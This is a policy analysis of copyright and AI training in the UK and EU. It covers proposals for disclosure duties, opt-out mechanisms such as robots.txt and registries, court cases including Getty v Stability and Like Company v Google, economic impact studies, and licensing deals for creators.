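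Two days later, a minister warned peers that the whole Bill could fall, including measures unrelated to AI, if the Lords kept insisting on an amendment that the Commons would not accept, which is known as "double insistence" (Hansard). On 11 June a composer allied with Kidron reminded the Lords that both of them had said the week before that they did not want this to happen (Hansard). The two Houses agreed the Bill that day, with reporting duties for the government but no disclosure duty for developers, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025).

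### Four designs for a duty

The amendments left open how a disclosure duty should work in practice. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What a rights holder would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of works | The individual works, or the files and web addresses that contain them | Expensive if developers must identify every work and its owner |
| Summary of sources | The main datasets and types of material | Often too general to show whether a developer used a particular work |
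| Naming of web crawlers | Who collected material from a website, and why | Misses works taken from other websites or existing datasets |
| Presumption of use | A court would assume that the developer used the work unless it proved otherwise | Helps only someone who is able to sue |

Many rights holders want a list of the works used in training. According to the UK government, the News Media Association asked for file names, digital identifiers and the name of the publisher whose site the developer had scraped. RELX said a public list would also let businesses check the quality of the works used to train a model.

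Other respondents suggested two levels of disclosure. Developers would publish the datasets they used, and a rights holder who suspected infringement could ask about individual works. Such a request might resemble a subject access request, which people use to find out what personal data an organisation holds about them. This would keep most details private, but a photographer would have to send a request to every developer that might have used her pictures.

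The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give a summary of their training sources that is "sufficiently detailed" but need not list every work. Under an official template published in July 2025, providers must give the types and amounts of data, the main public datasets, with links to the large ones, and the web crawlers used. They must also state whether they trained on their own users' data or on synthetic data, and describe how they deal with rights reservations.

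A summary like this is most useful when the datasets it names are public and searchable, as LAION's lists were. If a developer builds a private dataset with its own crawler, a photographer may learn the crawler's name but not whether it collected her pictures.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires less detail. Developers of generative AI must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including who owns them, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyright material. Knowing whether a developer licensed its data could help in negotiations. But almost any large collection of web pages contains copyright material, so a photographer learns very little when a developer confirms this.

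It is too early to judge how well either law works. Participants in the UK government's working groups said in late 2025 that the EU rules were still becoming established. As enacted, the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of these models only from August 2026, and gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. By December 2026, there had been little time to see what happens to a provider whose summary is too vague.

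Naming web crawlers would give website owners more control over future copying. Most major AI companies already publish information about their crawlers, but some operators use unlabelled ones to get around website owners' instructions. Even when a crawler is labelled accurately, the website owner may not learn who eventually uses the material. A photographer who saw Common Crawl in her website's records would not have known that her pictures might reach Stability through LAION's lists. Some respondents therefore also wanted developers to disclose who later uses the crawled data.

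A presumption of use would shift the burden of proof to the developer. For example, if a photographer showed that a developer's crawler had visited the website where she displayed her pictures, the court would presume that the developer had trained on them unless the developer proved otherwise. UK copyright law already uses presumptions. Under section 27(4) of the CDPA, if a claimant shows that an article is a copy of a work that is or has been in copyright, the court presumes that the article was made while the copyright lasted.

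Under a rebuttable presumption that a developer had used a work in training, a developer with good records could defend itself without publishing anything. One without records would probably lose, so all developers would have a reason to keep them. The presumption could be harsh on a start-up that adapts another company's model, unless it covered only the start-up's own training. It also would not have saved Getty's training claim, because Stability did not dispute that it had used the sample works. Getty would have needed a presumption about where the training took place, and Stability might have rebutted that with records from Amazon.

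### Secrecy, scale and cost

Developers object that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets, because a model's quality depends partly on the choice of training data. The EU lets providers withhold information that would compromise their trade secrets, which protects them but also gives them a reason to describe their training data vaguely.

The Getty trial suggests that a court can examine evidence while protecting secrets. The parties marked some documents confidential, and the judge heard parts of the evidence in private. During the trial, she found that they had used the label too widely in some instances and told both sides to review it. The published judgment has only two very minor redactions (paras 71–73). Two-level disclosure therefore answers the objection about secrecy better than a public list, which competitors could also read.

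Developers say identifying every work would be difficult and expensive, because ownership is often unclear and they do not use everything they collect. The Startup Coalition said software could not do the job accurately without people checking the results. It feared that new companies could not afford these checks and would leave the market.

Many creative organisations replied that developers must already know what they trained on and would only have to keep a record of it. This is not always true, since Stability had to investigate its own older models in the Getty case. That is a good reason to require records from the start, because reconstructing them years later is much harder.

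Developers also do not need to identify the owners. They could publish the web addresses of the files they used and let rights holders search the list for their own work. LAION published billions of addresses this way. A developer would have to record which files remained after filtering, and the method would not work for scanned books or private archives. But for pictures taken from the open web, this method would avoid most of the work that developers say is impractical.

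Small firms have a stronger case on cost, particularly if they have to follow different rules in the UK and the EU. Several AI providers favoured close alignment with the EU for this reason, although many creative organisations doubted that the EU's approach would work. Hugging Face said that documentation is not an undue burden when developers have suitable tools, and found that its best-documented datasets were the most downloaded. But its experience is mostly with people who chose to share their data, so it is weaker evidence about companies that want to keep theirs private.

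Parliament could ask start-ups that adapt an existing model to disclose only the data they add, since they cannot disclose the original developer's training data if they do not know what it contains. The added dataset would usually be much smaller than the original developer's.

### Best practice or a legal duty

More than 90% of those who answered the question in the 2024 consultation said developers should disclose their sources, although creators and their organisations sent most of the responses. Technology companies also supported greater transparency in general. The two groups disagree about how much detail developers should give and whether the law should require it. The government's working groups did not settle either point.

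The UK government wants developers based abroad to help draw up the best practice it proposed in March 2026. It would consider giving a regulator a role if it later legislated. Separately, the Competition and Markets Authority was consulting on whether Google should have to explain how it uses publishers' content in its AI search results, but the proposal would not cover AI developers generally.

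The government kept to this position in August when it answered Phelan's petition for a legal duty of disclosure. It said any requirement would have to be workable, proportionate and provide information that is useful in practice. After the reply, the petition was still far short of the 100,000 signatures it needed by 29 October for Parliament to consider a debate.

The government's test is reasonable, and a two-level duty with lighter rules for small firms could probably meet it. Voluntary best practice is less likely to meet it, because a developer that discloses its sources makes itself easier to sue. Stability's model cards for versions 1 and 2 helped Getty to trace its pictures. The cards for SD XL, which Stability released after Getty sued, no longer recorded how the company had trained the model (para 42). The judgment does not explain the change, but under a voluntary scheme any developer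 could leave out the same information.

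## Whether an opt-out would give rights holders control

An opt-out is meant to let a photographer refuse before a developer copies her work, whereas disclosure would show her what the developer had already copied. The government proposed an opt-out as option 3 in its 2024 consultation, then dropped its preference for that option in March 2026 after strong opposition and doubts about the evidence. The European Union already has a similar rule, so courts there have begun to test how much control an opt-out gives.

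### How the exception would work

At present, a UK photographer keeps her right to refuse commercial training in the UK without doing anything. Under option 3, she would have had to opt out in a form that software can read. Otherwise, a developer with lawful access to her pictures could have copied them for data mining of any kind, including commercial AI training.

The UK government's examples of lawful access were works that are free to view online and works that a developer can reach under a contract such as a subscription. The lawful access condition is meant to let owners take data mining into account when they set their terms and prices. This helps a journal publisher with a paywall much more than a photographer who puts her portfolio online for free to attract clients. Rights holders told the government that paying to listen to music on a streaming service should not allow anyone to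 mine it, while some researchers feared that a cautious reading of "lawful access" would hinder their work.

The exception would cover only copying. A developer could download and analyse a photograph but not publish it, and a model's output could still infringe copyright if it reproduced the photograph.

Option 3 closely followed Article 4 of the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. Like Option 3, Article 4 requires lawful access, covers commercial mining and lets owners reserve their rights. For online works, they should do this by machine-readable means. These can include metadata or a website's terms and conditions, according to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*. A separate EU exception for scientific research has no opt-out.

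The British proposal differed from the EU's law in two useful ways. It expressly covered AI training, whereas the EU adopted Article 4 before today's chatbots existed and left courts to decide whether "text and data mining" includes training them. The government also wanted to be clearer than the EU about which reservations of rights count.

### Three ways to opt out

A website's robots.txt file contains instructions for crawlers, the programs that visit sites automatically. The instructions can apply to all crawlers or only to named ones. To keep OpenAI's training crawler away, for example, a photographer would name GPTBot and bar it from every page.

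A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. It also applies to a website rather than a work, so only the person who runs the site can use it. If she lists only the crawlers she knows about, the file won't cover others, but if she asks all crawlers to stay away, her site may disappear from search engines.

Robots.txt also gives owners more control over a crawler's visit than over what happens afterwards. Common Crawl might collect a page before the owner changes the file, and a developer working from a list of links like LAION's might download a picture from that page years later without checking the file again.

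Metadata is information stored inside a file. Photographers already use it for names and captions, and the standard that many picture agencies follow has had a field for data-mining permissions since 2023. Anyone whose software opens the file can read those permissions, wherever the file has been copied.

But many websites remove metadata when they resize a picture, and screenshots don't include it. The photographer cannot add it to copies that other people already hold. Developers also normally have to download a file before they can read an instruction in its metadata not to copy it.

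**A registry** is a central list of reserved works that developers check before training. Some registries list web addresses, which protects only the copies at those addresses. A better design stores a digital fingerprint of each picture, so software can recognise the same picture elsewhere.

A registry works only if developers consult it, which they have little reason to do unless the law requires it. Fingerprints can miss a heavily cropped or edited picture. Someone also has to check that people own the works they register, and photographers have to know the registry exists.

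### Which copies each tool protects

Suppose a photographer puts a picture of a flooded street on her website and licenses it through an agency. A newspaper publishes it, and a reader reposts the newspaper's version on a blog. A developer's crawler could find any of the four copies.

| Copy | Robots.txt | Metadata | Registry using fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer's own site | Protects it if she sets up the file correctly | Protects it if she adds the instruction before uploading | Protects it |
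| Agency's site | Depends on the agency | Depends on whether the agency keeps her instruction | Protects it |
| Newspaper's site | Depends on the newspaper | Often lost when the newspaper resizes the picture | Protects it unless the newspaper has cropped it too heavily |
| Reader's repost | Depends on whoever runs the blog's website | Probably lost already | Protects it if the software still recognises it |

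An opt-out signal protects a copy only if the developer looks for the signal and obeys it. Even then, the photographer controls robots.txt for only one of the four copies. She could ask the agency to block crawlers and to require its customers to do the same, but she has no contract with the reader.

The law would therefore have to specify whether the photographer has reserved the picture or only a particular copy of it. Rights holders want the wider rule. The Alliance for IP told the UK government that a reservation must apply "irrespective of when, where and how" somebody might copy the work. Many AI developers want signals tied to a location, which their crawlers can read as they collect data. Under a location-based rule, a developer could use the picture if it found just one of the four copies without a reservation.

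A developer also arguably has no lawful access to the reposted picture if the reader had no right to post it. But a crawler cannot easily tell a licensed picture from a stolen one. On the EU rule, *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Court of Justice's adviser would bar developers from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, which hold unlicensed copies of books and papers. That bar would be easier to apply to a pirated book collection than to one stolen photograph on an ordinary blog.

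### How many owners opt out, and whether crawlers obey

Large publishers have used robots.txt heavily, and almost half of news publishers were already blocking OpenAI's crawler in 2023. *Consent in Crisis*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), examined 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in AI training datasets. It found that robots.txt fully restricted about 5% of C4, a widely used collection of web text, and about 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources.

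The same study found that websites' terms of service restricted crawling for about 45% of C4. The amount of text a developer may use could therefore depend heavily on whether ordinary written terms count as a valid opt-out. These figures are from 2024 and concern text, so they may not hold for photographs.

Registries have had a smaller effect. In December 2022 Stability agreed to let artists opt out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3 through Have I Been Trained, a website run by the company Spawning. By March 2023 Spawning had counted about 80 million opted-out artworks, most of them from partner platforms rather than individual artists. That is equivalent to less than 2% of the number of image-text pairs in LAION-5B.

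Evidence on compliance is worse for rights holders. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in the last quarter of 2024. This figure may overstate the problem for AI training, because TollBit has a commercial interest in it and many bots fetch a page to answer one user's question rather than to train a model. It also misses crawlers that successfully pretend to be human visitors.

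An exception would at least give robots.txt legal force. The UK government said it would treat publishers' existing blocks on crawlers as valid opt-outs, so a developer that ignored one in the UK could not rely on the exception. The rights holder would still have to discover the copying and sue, which is difficult without disclosure.

### The dilemma in the March 2026 report

Developers feared that rights holders would opt out most works, while creators expected that few would opt out. The UK government considered both possibilities. If the developers are right, an opt-out might have much the same effect as the present law. Large companies could fill the gaps from other sources, but start-ups might not be able to.

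If the creators are right, the exception would work much like option 2. Rights holders said they would then be "competing with free" when they tried to sell licences.

The evidence from C4 suggests that both could happen at once. Well-run websites with valuable material opt out much more often than the web as a whole. A national newspaper has staff who can maintain a list of crawlers, while an illustrator may not know that such lists exist. Many people sent the consultation a template response that also predicted small creators would be "the least likely to reserve their rights". The Creators' Rights Alliance called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for large volumes of work.

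Under this mixed outcome, developers would get plenty of data but would still have to negotiate for much of the best material. Large rights holders would keep most of their bargaining power. The works available for free would come disproportionately from people who had never decided whether to allow AI training.

Better tools could reduce this problem. A single free registry that recognised copies anywhere on the web would make opting out much easier for an illustrator. But more works would then be reserved, as several developers of foundation models feared, so ministers could not make the opt-out more effective for creators without making the exception less useful to developers.

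*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, accepts that easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for the data's owners. It still favours an opt-out, partly because licensing every item would be a major barrier to developers, and partly because owners can also sue over a model's output. Suing helps only when the output reproduces protected expression. It would not help an illustrator who loses work to a model that learned from her pictures but does not reproduce them in its output.

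### Late opt-outs and shared works

Suppose a developer downloads the flood picture in January, trains a model on it in March, and plans to train another in September. The photographer opts out in June. The law could handle this in at least three ways:

- Her opt-out applies only to later downloads, so the developer can use its stored copy in September.
- The developer must remove the picture before September but can keep the March model.
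- The developer must also withdraw or retrain the March model.

Many developers prefer the first rule, but it favours whoever collected the most data before owners had heard of the opt-out. OpenAI objected to any rule like the second. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for access to information for research, told the UK government that people would have to "relicense access to content they already have lawful access to".

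The third rule would give creators the most control, but it would be by far the most expensive to follow. With billions of works in a dataset, somebody would probably opt out every day.

A registry looks like the best compromise. Developers already filter their datasets before training, so they could compare them with an updated registry without having a lawyer look at each work. Checking thousands of separate websites would be much harder.

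Consultation respondents pointed out that the status of a shared work may be unclear if one collaborator opts out and another does not. Where two people jointly own the copyright in a song, section 173 of the CDPA treats a reference to "the copyright owner" as meaning both of them, so a licence needs the agreement of both. If the same rule applied to an opt-out, both might have to opt out. Parliament could avoid this by allowing any joint owner to reserve the work, which would fit better with the present rule that each can refuse a licence.

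The situation is simpler when different people own separate rights. If a songwriter opts out but the record label does not, a developer cannot copy the recording without also copying the song. The songwriter's opt-out would therefore protect both if the developer could find it, but the label's robots.txt file would not show it.

### What counts as an opt-out in Europe

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures in 2021 while assembling a dataset. LAION had taken a watermarked preview from a picture agency's website, whose terms prohibited the use of automated programs. Kneschke argued that these terms reserved the rights in his picture.

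The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research. It did not need to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid opt-out, but suggested they might be, because modern software can interpret ordinary language. In December 2025 the city's higher court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It held that the general exception also protected LAION, and that the agency's terms were not machine-readable by 2021 standards.

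As the UK government observed, the Hamburg courts found that the opt-out exception covers copies made while assembling a dataset as a step towards AI training, which helps developers. The ruling on the agency's terms leaves uncertainty, because whether a sentence counts as an opt-out depends on what software could do at the time, so the same sentence might have failed in 2021 but succeed now.

In 2024, a court in Amsterdam held that publishers that used robots.txt to block certain AI crawlers by name had not reserved their rights against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company whose crawler they had not named. On this approach, a publisher that blocks crawlers by name opts out only of those it names.

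Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* contrasts the Hamburg approach, which treats an opt-out as a declaration to people, with the Amsterdam approach, which treats it as an instruction to machines. Hamburg's higher court has since narrowed the gap by also requiring an opt-out that software could process, so a rights holder who relied on ordinary language could have lost in either city.

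A study for the European Parliament recommended that lawmakers clarify or revise Article 4 to avoid unintended loopholes in licensing, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament's new study on generative AI and copyright calls for overhaul*. Biga, whose position is much closer to the developers', also wants clear criteria and standard machine-readable reservations. If the UK Parliament ever returned to option 3, it would be sensible to list the valid ways to reserve rights in regulations and update the list as the technology changes.

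### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that Gemini reproduced them in its answers. The company's main example was a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's summary gave the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

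On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, published an opinion on the case. He recommended that they refuse to answer the two questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because the publishers' right at issue covers only "online use" of a press publication, which training is not. He added for completeness that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Rijo notes that owners can still opt out.

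The opinion also considers the three-step test, which Ed Newton-Rex had relied on to oppose an exception. The Advocate General accepted that a market in training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but concluded that Article 4 passes the test.

This weakens Newton-Rex's argument, because the UK is bound by the same test, but it does not settle the point. Szpunar (2026) warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. The Court of Justice does not have to follow him, and its rulings do not bind UK courts. His conclusion also concerns an exception with an opt-out, so option 2 would not necessarily pass the test.

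Some academics would go further in the developers' favour. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training itself is not reproduction, because a language model encodes statistical patterns rather than protected expression. As a fallback, Bonadio relies on the Article 4 exception where there is no valid opt-out. Szpunar disagreed on the first point, finding that training does involve copying, so developers would still need the exception.

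The rest of the opinion concerns chatbots that retrieve articles from the web to answer questions, a use that option 3 would also have covered. The chatbot's provider can infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer copies the article's expression so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. The Advocate General rejected Google's argument that publishers consent to this use by leaving their articles open to everyone.

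He thought these rules would give publishers a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. But as the opinion acknowledges, and Schrepel (2026) points out in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may therefore become less visible in search results. It could lose many readers, while Google could answer readers' questions using articles from other newspapers.

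This is a good objection to treating robots.txt as real control over a company that also runs the dominant search engine. It applies less to a developer such as Anthropic, whose crawlers a publisher can block without losing its place in Google's results. Google-Extended already lets publishers opt out of training without leaving search. The problem is more serious for answers drawn from live web pages, and copyright law alone may not solve it.

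### Australia reconsiders

British rights holders have often cited Australia, which ruled out a new exception for AI training in October 2025. A year later, leaked slides showed Australian officials testing opt-outs, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The slides do not mean that Australia has changed its policy, because officials often test ideas that ministers never adopt. But the slides make Australia a less reliable example for campaigners who want the UK to rule out an exception permanently.

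### What an exception would change after the Getty ruling

An opt-out exception would address the question Getty abandoned at trial, because it would make commercial training in the UK lawful for any picture that was lawfully accessible and whose rights holder had not opted out. Getty could have opted out all the pictures on its own websites quite easily, but its customers publish the same pictures on thousands of other sites.

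The exception would not give British rights holders control over training abroad, because an opt-out under the UK statute would not bind a developer that copied the flood picture in Virginia.

The exception would also not directly change the law on imported models. The UK government explained that the exception would permit copying for data mining but leave the rules on secondary infringement as they are.

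There could be an indirect effect if Getty wins its appeal, because a court would then have to ask whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. If Parliament had by then allowed unlicensed training on works that had not been opted out, the answer for those works could be no. Even after winning the argument about section 27, rights holders might be able to use it against models trained after the change only for works they had opted out.

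## What a change in the law would do to AI investment and creators' income

Developers say a copyright exception would bring AI training to the UK, while rights holders say it would deprive them of licence fees. The UK government examined both claims in its March 2026 impact assessment but did not quantify either effect.

### The government's impact assessment

Officials compared three possible changes with option 0, which leaves the law as it is. They could not predict how the licensing market would develop, so they used two versions of option 0. In one, developers keep training in countries with permissive laws and buy few licences for works that are free to view online. In the other, foreign court rulings, policy changes abroad or better blocking tools lead developers to license more of those works.

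They also had to make assumptions about details that the 2024 consultation left open. Under option 1, UK copyright law would apply to the training of every model offered in the UK, wherever the training took place. Option 2 would resemble Singapore's exception, which requires lawful access but has no general fairness test. Option 3 would add transparency duties but place no new copyright requirements on models trained abroad.

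| Option | Creators' licensing income | AI development in the UK | Figures given for what could be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Grows, but slowly if training abroad stays free | No frontier training, and possible limits on fine-tuning | AI sector worth £20–90 billion a year by 2030 |
| 1: licensing in all cases | Could rise most, unless developers leave | Still no frontier training, and higher costs | £2 billion of frontier development work; £55–140 billion from AI use in 2030 |
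| 2: broad exception | Likely to fall by an uncertain amount | The most favourable option, if other barriers also fall | £2 billion of frontier development work and £8 billion in the wider AI sector |
| 3: exception with opt-out | Could rise or fall | Better than now, but less attractive than option 2 | None specific to this option |

The figures in the last column show the size of each activity, not how much a change in copyright law would add or remove. For the 2030 projection, officials started with the AI sector's contribution of £11.8 billion in 2024 and applied annual growth of 10% to 40%, based on earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. The resulting range is so wide that it could easily hide the effect of copyright. The estimate for AI use comes from the OECD, which expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to UK productivity growth.

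The £146 billion that the creative industries contributed in 2024 includes £62 billion from IT, software and computer services, a category that covers much of the AI sector. Comparing £146 billion for creators with £12 billion for AI therefore counts some AI companies on both sides.

Officials declined to estimate the costs and benefits of any option in pounds or to name a preferred one. They did not assess alternatives such as a levy, which they said needed more development first. If ministers introduce a bill, they will have to publish a full assessment with it. The government has commissioned research that it hopes will show how to quantify the effects.

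The most direct evidence on AI use suggests copyright is a minor obstacle. In an official survey, around 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. In research commissioned by Microsoft, Public First found that 39% of firms already doing text and data mining saw legal risk as a barrier to using more AI. These firms are much more likely than businesses in general to encounter copyright problems, but the figure covers every kind of legal risk.

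Officials expected small creative firms to face their highest compliance costs under option 3, and thought option 1 could be the most expensive for small AI companies.

### Studies by interested parties and academics

Other researchers have published totals, but the largest are for the European Union, and technology companies or their trade bodies paid for them. Meta funded Biga's brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. In its central scenario, the EU's opt-out rule yields €942 billion more GDP by 2035 than a rule that requires permission first. An exception without an opt-out would yield €1.2 trillion more, so Biga puts the cost of letting copyright owners opt out at €258 billion.

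This comparison assumes that requiring permission would substantially slow AI development, which the two sides dispute. The UK already requires permission for most commercial training on its territory, yet its AI sector more than doubled its output between 2023 and 2024, according to the UK government. The sector might have grown faster under a looser law, but the figures make it harder to assume that a strict one stops growth.

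Google and CCIA Europe commissioned a second study from Implement Consulting Group, *The TDM equation* (Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen, 2026). It estimated that restricting commercial text and data mining would put €600 billion a year of EU gains at risk. Of this, €275 billion would come from less powerful AI, €175 billion from a one-year delay in adoption, and €150 billion from lost research and AI development.

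These results depend heavily on how much AI will raise productivity. Thelle and colleagues expect a net boost of about 0.35 percentage points a year, five times the estimate they cite from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The study's largest item would also be hard to apply to a British exception, because if developers train the leading models in the United States, a change in UK law would have little effect on how powerful those models are.

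Biga expects gains of €1.2 trillion only if copyright owners cannot opt out, whereas Thelle and colleagues expect gains of that size from AI adoption under the present opt-out rule. If Thelle and colleagues are right, it is unclear whether the opt-out costs the EU anything.

Other research compares countries. The academic Christian Peukert found that countries with broader copyright exceptions had more AI patents and new AI ventures. An earlier study by Michael Palmedo linked fair use laws to 5.25% more research spending by technology and hardware firms. CEPA's *Europe's Copyright Trap Stalls AI Ambitions* attributes part of Europe's investment gap with the United States to EU copyright limits. Private investors put more than €101 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, compared with €18 billion in Europe.

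Such comparisons cannot show that copyright caused the difference, because the United States also has more venture capital and larger technology companies. The UK's AI sector ranks third in the world, ahead of those in Japan and Singapore, even though both countries have much broader copyright exceptions than the UK.

Fewer researchers have studied what creators would lose. Goldberg and Lam, cited by the UK government, suggested that a very permissive law could reduce the supply of human work that future models depend on. In Yang and Zhang's theoretical model, looser copyright improves AI when existing data is plentiful but holds it back when data is scarce, because people have less reason to create more. Thelle and colleagues mention only the finding for plentiful data, which favours developers.

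British think tanks disagree too. The Centre for British Progress predicts that a full licensing requirement would greatly damage AI adoption in the UK, while the Social Market Foundation expects adoption to continue quickly whatever the UK decides about copyright.

### How developers choose where to train

Training a frontier model takes skilled engineers, a very large number of specialised processors, and enough electricity to run them for weeks or months. The UK government lists staff, hardware and energy as the main costs. The worldwide market for AI training data was worth £2.2 billion, around 1% of the £197 billion that investors put into AI in 2024. This percentage is low partly because developers take so much data without paying, and it would be higher if they had to license everything.

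Engineers who develop AI models do not have to work near the processors that train them. Officials knew of no frontier models being trained in UK data centres, but people in the UK help develop frontier models that companies train elsewhere, and this work contributed about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. Moving the training to Britain would therefore bring more business to data centres, but it would not necessarily create many more research jobs.

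Legal risk is also a cost, because a developer might have to pay damages or stop using a model. Suppose a training run costs £300 million in Britain and £240 million in Texas, where electricity is cheaper. Even if an exception removed the need for British licences, the developer would save £60 million by training in Texas. It would choose Britain only if it expected American lawsuits to add more than £60 million to its costs.

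UK-based companies produced around 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, around 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The government thinks copyright is probably a barrier for UK firms that want to train frontier models, but it also points to computing power and energy costs. The main change to UK copyright law on data mining during this period was the 2014 research exception, which loosened it. Copyright may have become a greater obstacle as models needed more data, but they also needed far more chips and electricity.

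In one survey, about one in three UK AI start-ups said they were considering relocating. The main reasons were better funding and access to a larger market, and fewer mentioned regulation.

A copyright exception is more likely to help smaller developers. Universities, healthcare companies and firms that fine-tune existing models need much less computing power, so high energy prices matter less to them. The government does not yet know how many of them are held back by copyright, and it has made this a priority for further research.

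### What American courts have and have not decided

For large developers, the value of a UK copyright exception depends mostly on how risky training is in the United States. The September 2026 ruling in *Thomson Reuters v Ross* made training there look somewhat riskier, though it concerned an unusual kind of AI.

Ross wanted its search engine to learn which passages in court judgments answer a lawyer's question. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and several passages graded by relevance. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that copyright protected the 2,243 headnotes at issue and that Ross had not made fair use of them.

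Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains how the court applied the four fair use factors:

- **Purpose.** Ross's users never saw the headnotes, but Westlaw and Ross both used them to help people find relevant law. The court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".
- **Nature of the work.** This slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.
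- **Amount taken.** Ross had copied a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but it could have written its questions from free judgments. The court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".
- **Effect on the market.** Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

A picture agency could use this reasoning against an image generator that competes with stock photography. The developer would answer that its model creates new pictures, which Ross's system could not do, and that it needs far more material than is available free of copyright. The Third Circuit did not have to decide between those arguments. Its ruling binds district courts in its circuit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026), but not courts in California or New York, where many of the largest AI cases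 are.

For creators' income, it matters whether courts count the loss of a possible training licence as harm to the market. The trial judge in Ross did, and thought there was obviously a potential market for data to train legal AI (quoted in Sookman (2025), *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*). Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the appeal ruling as rejecting fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. This reading goes much further than Brinsa's account, in which the court relied on Ross's plan to replace Westlaw.

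Campaigners on both sides expect the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS to matter. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the decision harms fair use. Lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested very soon in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

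In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a California judge decided in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to the largest payment so far, $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Mills reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026.

Anthropic had won on training and settled over pirated copies, so it is misleading of Mills to describe the settlement as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. It also set no precedent, and no appeal court reviewed the judge's decision. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to obtain books lawfully, but buying one copy of a book costs much less than licensing the right to train on it.

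American law is therefore less certain than developers sometimes suggest, but it is still more favourable to them than UK law. A company that buys a book and trains a commercial chatbot on it in California has a reasonable defence that it would probably lack if it trained the model in London.

### What developers pay for and who gets the money

The UK government counted about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 in which the content provider had a UK-based parent company. The count included the *Financial Times*, although its owner is Japanese. Only four AI companies, all American, made these deals. The money was a net gain to the UK economy, but the total is unknown because most of the terms are private.

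One of the few public prices comes from HarperCollins, whose deal with Microsoft reportedly paid authors $2,500 per book for permission to use their work in training. Hundreds of authors agreed. The amount per book in the Anthropic settlement was close to this, but it compensated rights holders for copies that Anthropic had already taken.

Most public deals appear to cover material that developers cannot simply download. Reddit turned a free source into a paid one when it stopped allowing crawlers to collect its users' posts without authorisation, then signed major deals with OpenAI and Google. Cloudflare, which manages internet traffic for many websites, is introducing a system that lets publishers charge crawlers for access. This could help small publishers that have no chance of negotiating with OpenAI, but only if developers want their pages enough to pay.

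Getty's agreement with OpenAI, announced in June 2026, lets ChatGPT display Getty's licensed pictures in search results (Gould, 2026, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*). It does not cover training, and a user who wants to reproduce a picture must still get a licence from Getty. The exact terms are not public. The deal gives Getty a new source of income without helping OpenAI build a competing image generator, so it is poor evidence of what a training licence is worth.

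Getty also sells its own image generator, which it trained only on licensed data. Its competitor Shutterstock has made licensing deals with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. These deals show that AI developers will pay for pictures, but Gould says licensing mostly benefits multi-million-dollar businesses. It is often unclear whether freelancers receive any of the money when a large company licenses their work. Visual artists in the UK had a median income of £12,500 in 2024, so even a modest payment could matter to them.

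Collective licences could reach more artists. An organisation such as DACS would license its members' works together and share out the fees. The artists would avoid the cost of negotiating, and an AI developer would get thousands of permissions at once. But each payment could be small. If a developer paid £5 million for the work of 50,000 artists and the organisation kept 15% for its costs, each artist would receive an average of £85.

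The UK government points out that artists may also receive a lower share than if they negotiated for themselves. The Council of Music Makers wants "explicit, specific and meaningful" consent from each creator, and does not accept that general terms in an old contract are enough. A collective licence can respect this by letting members decide whether to join, but every artist who stays out makes the licence less useful to developers.

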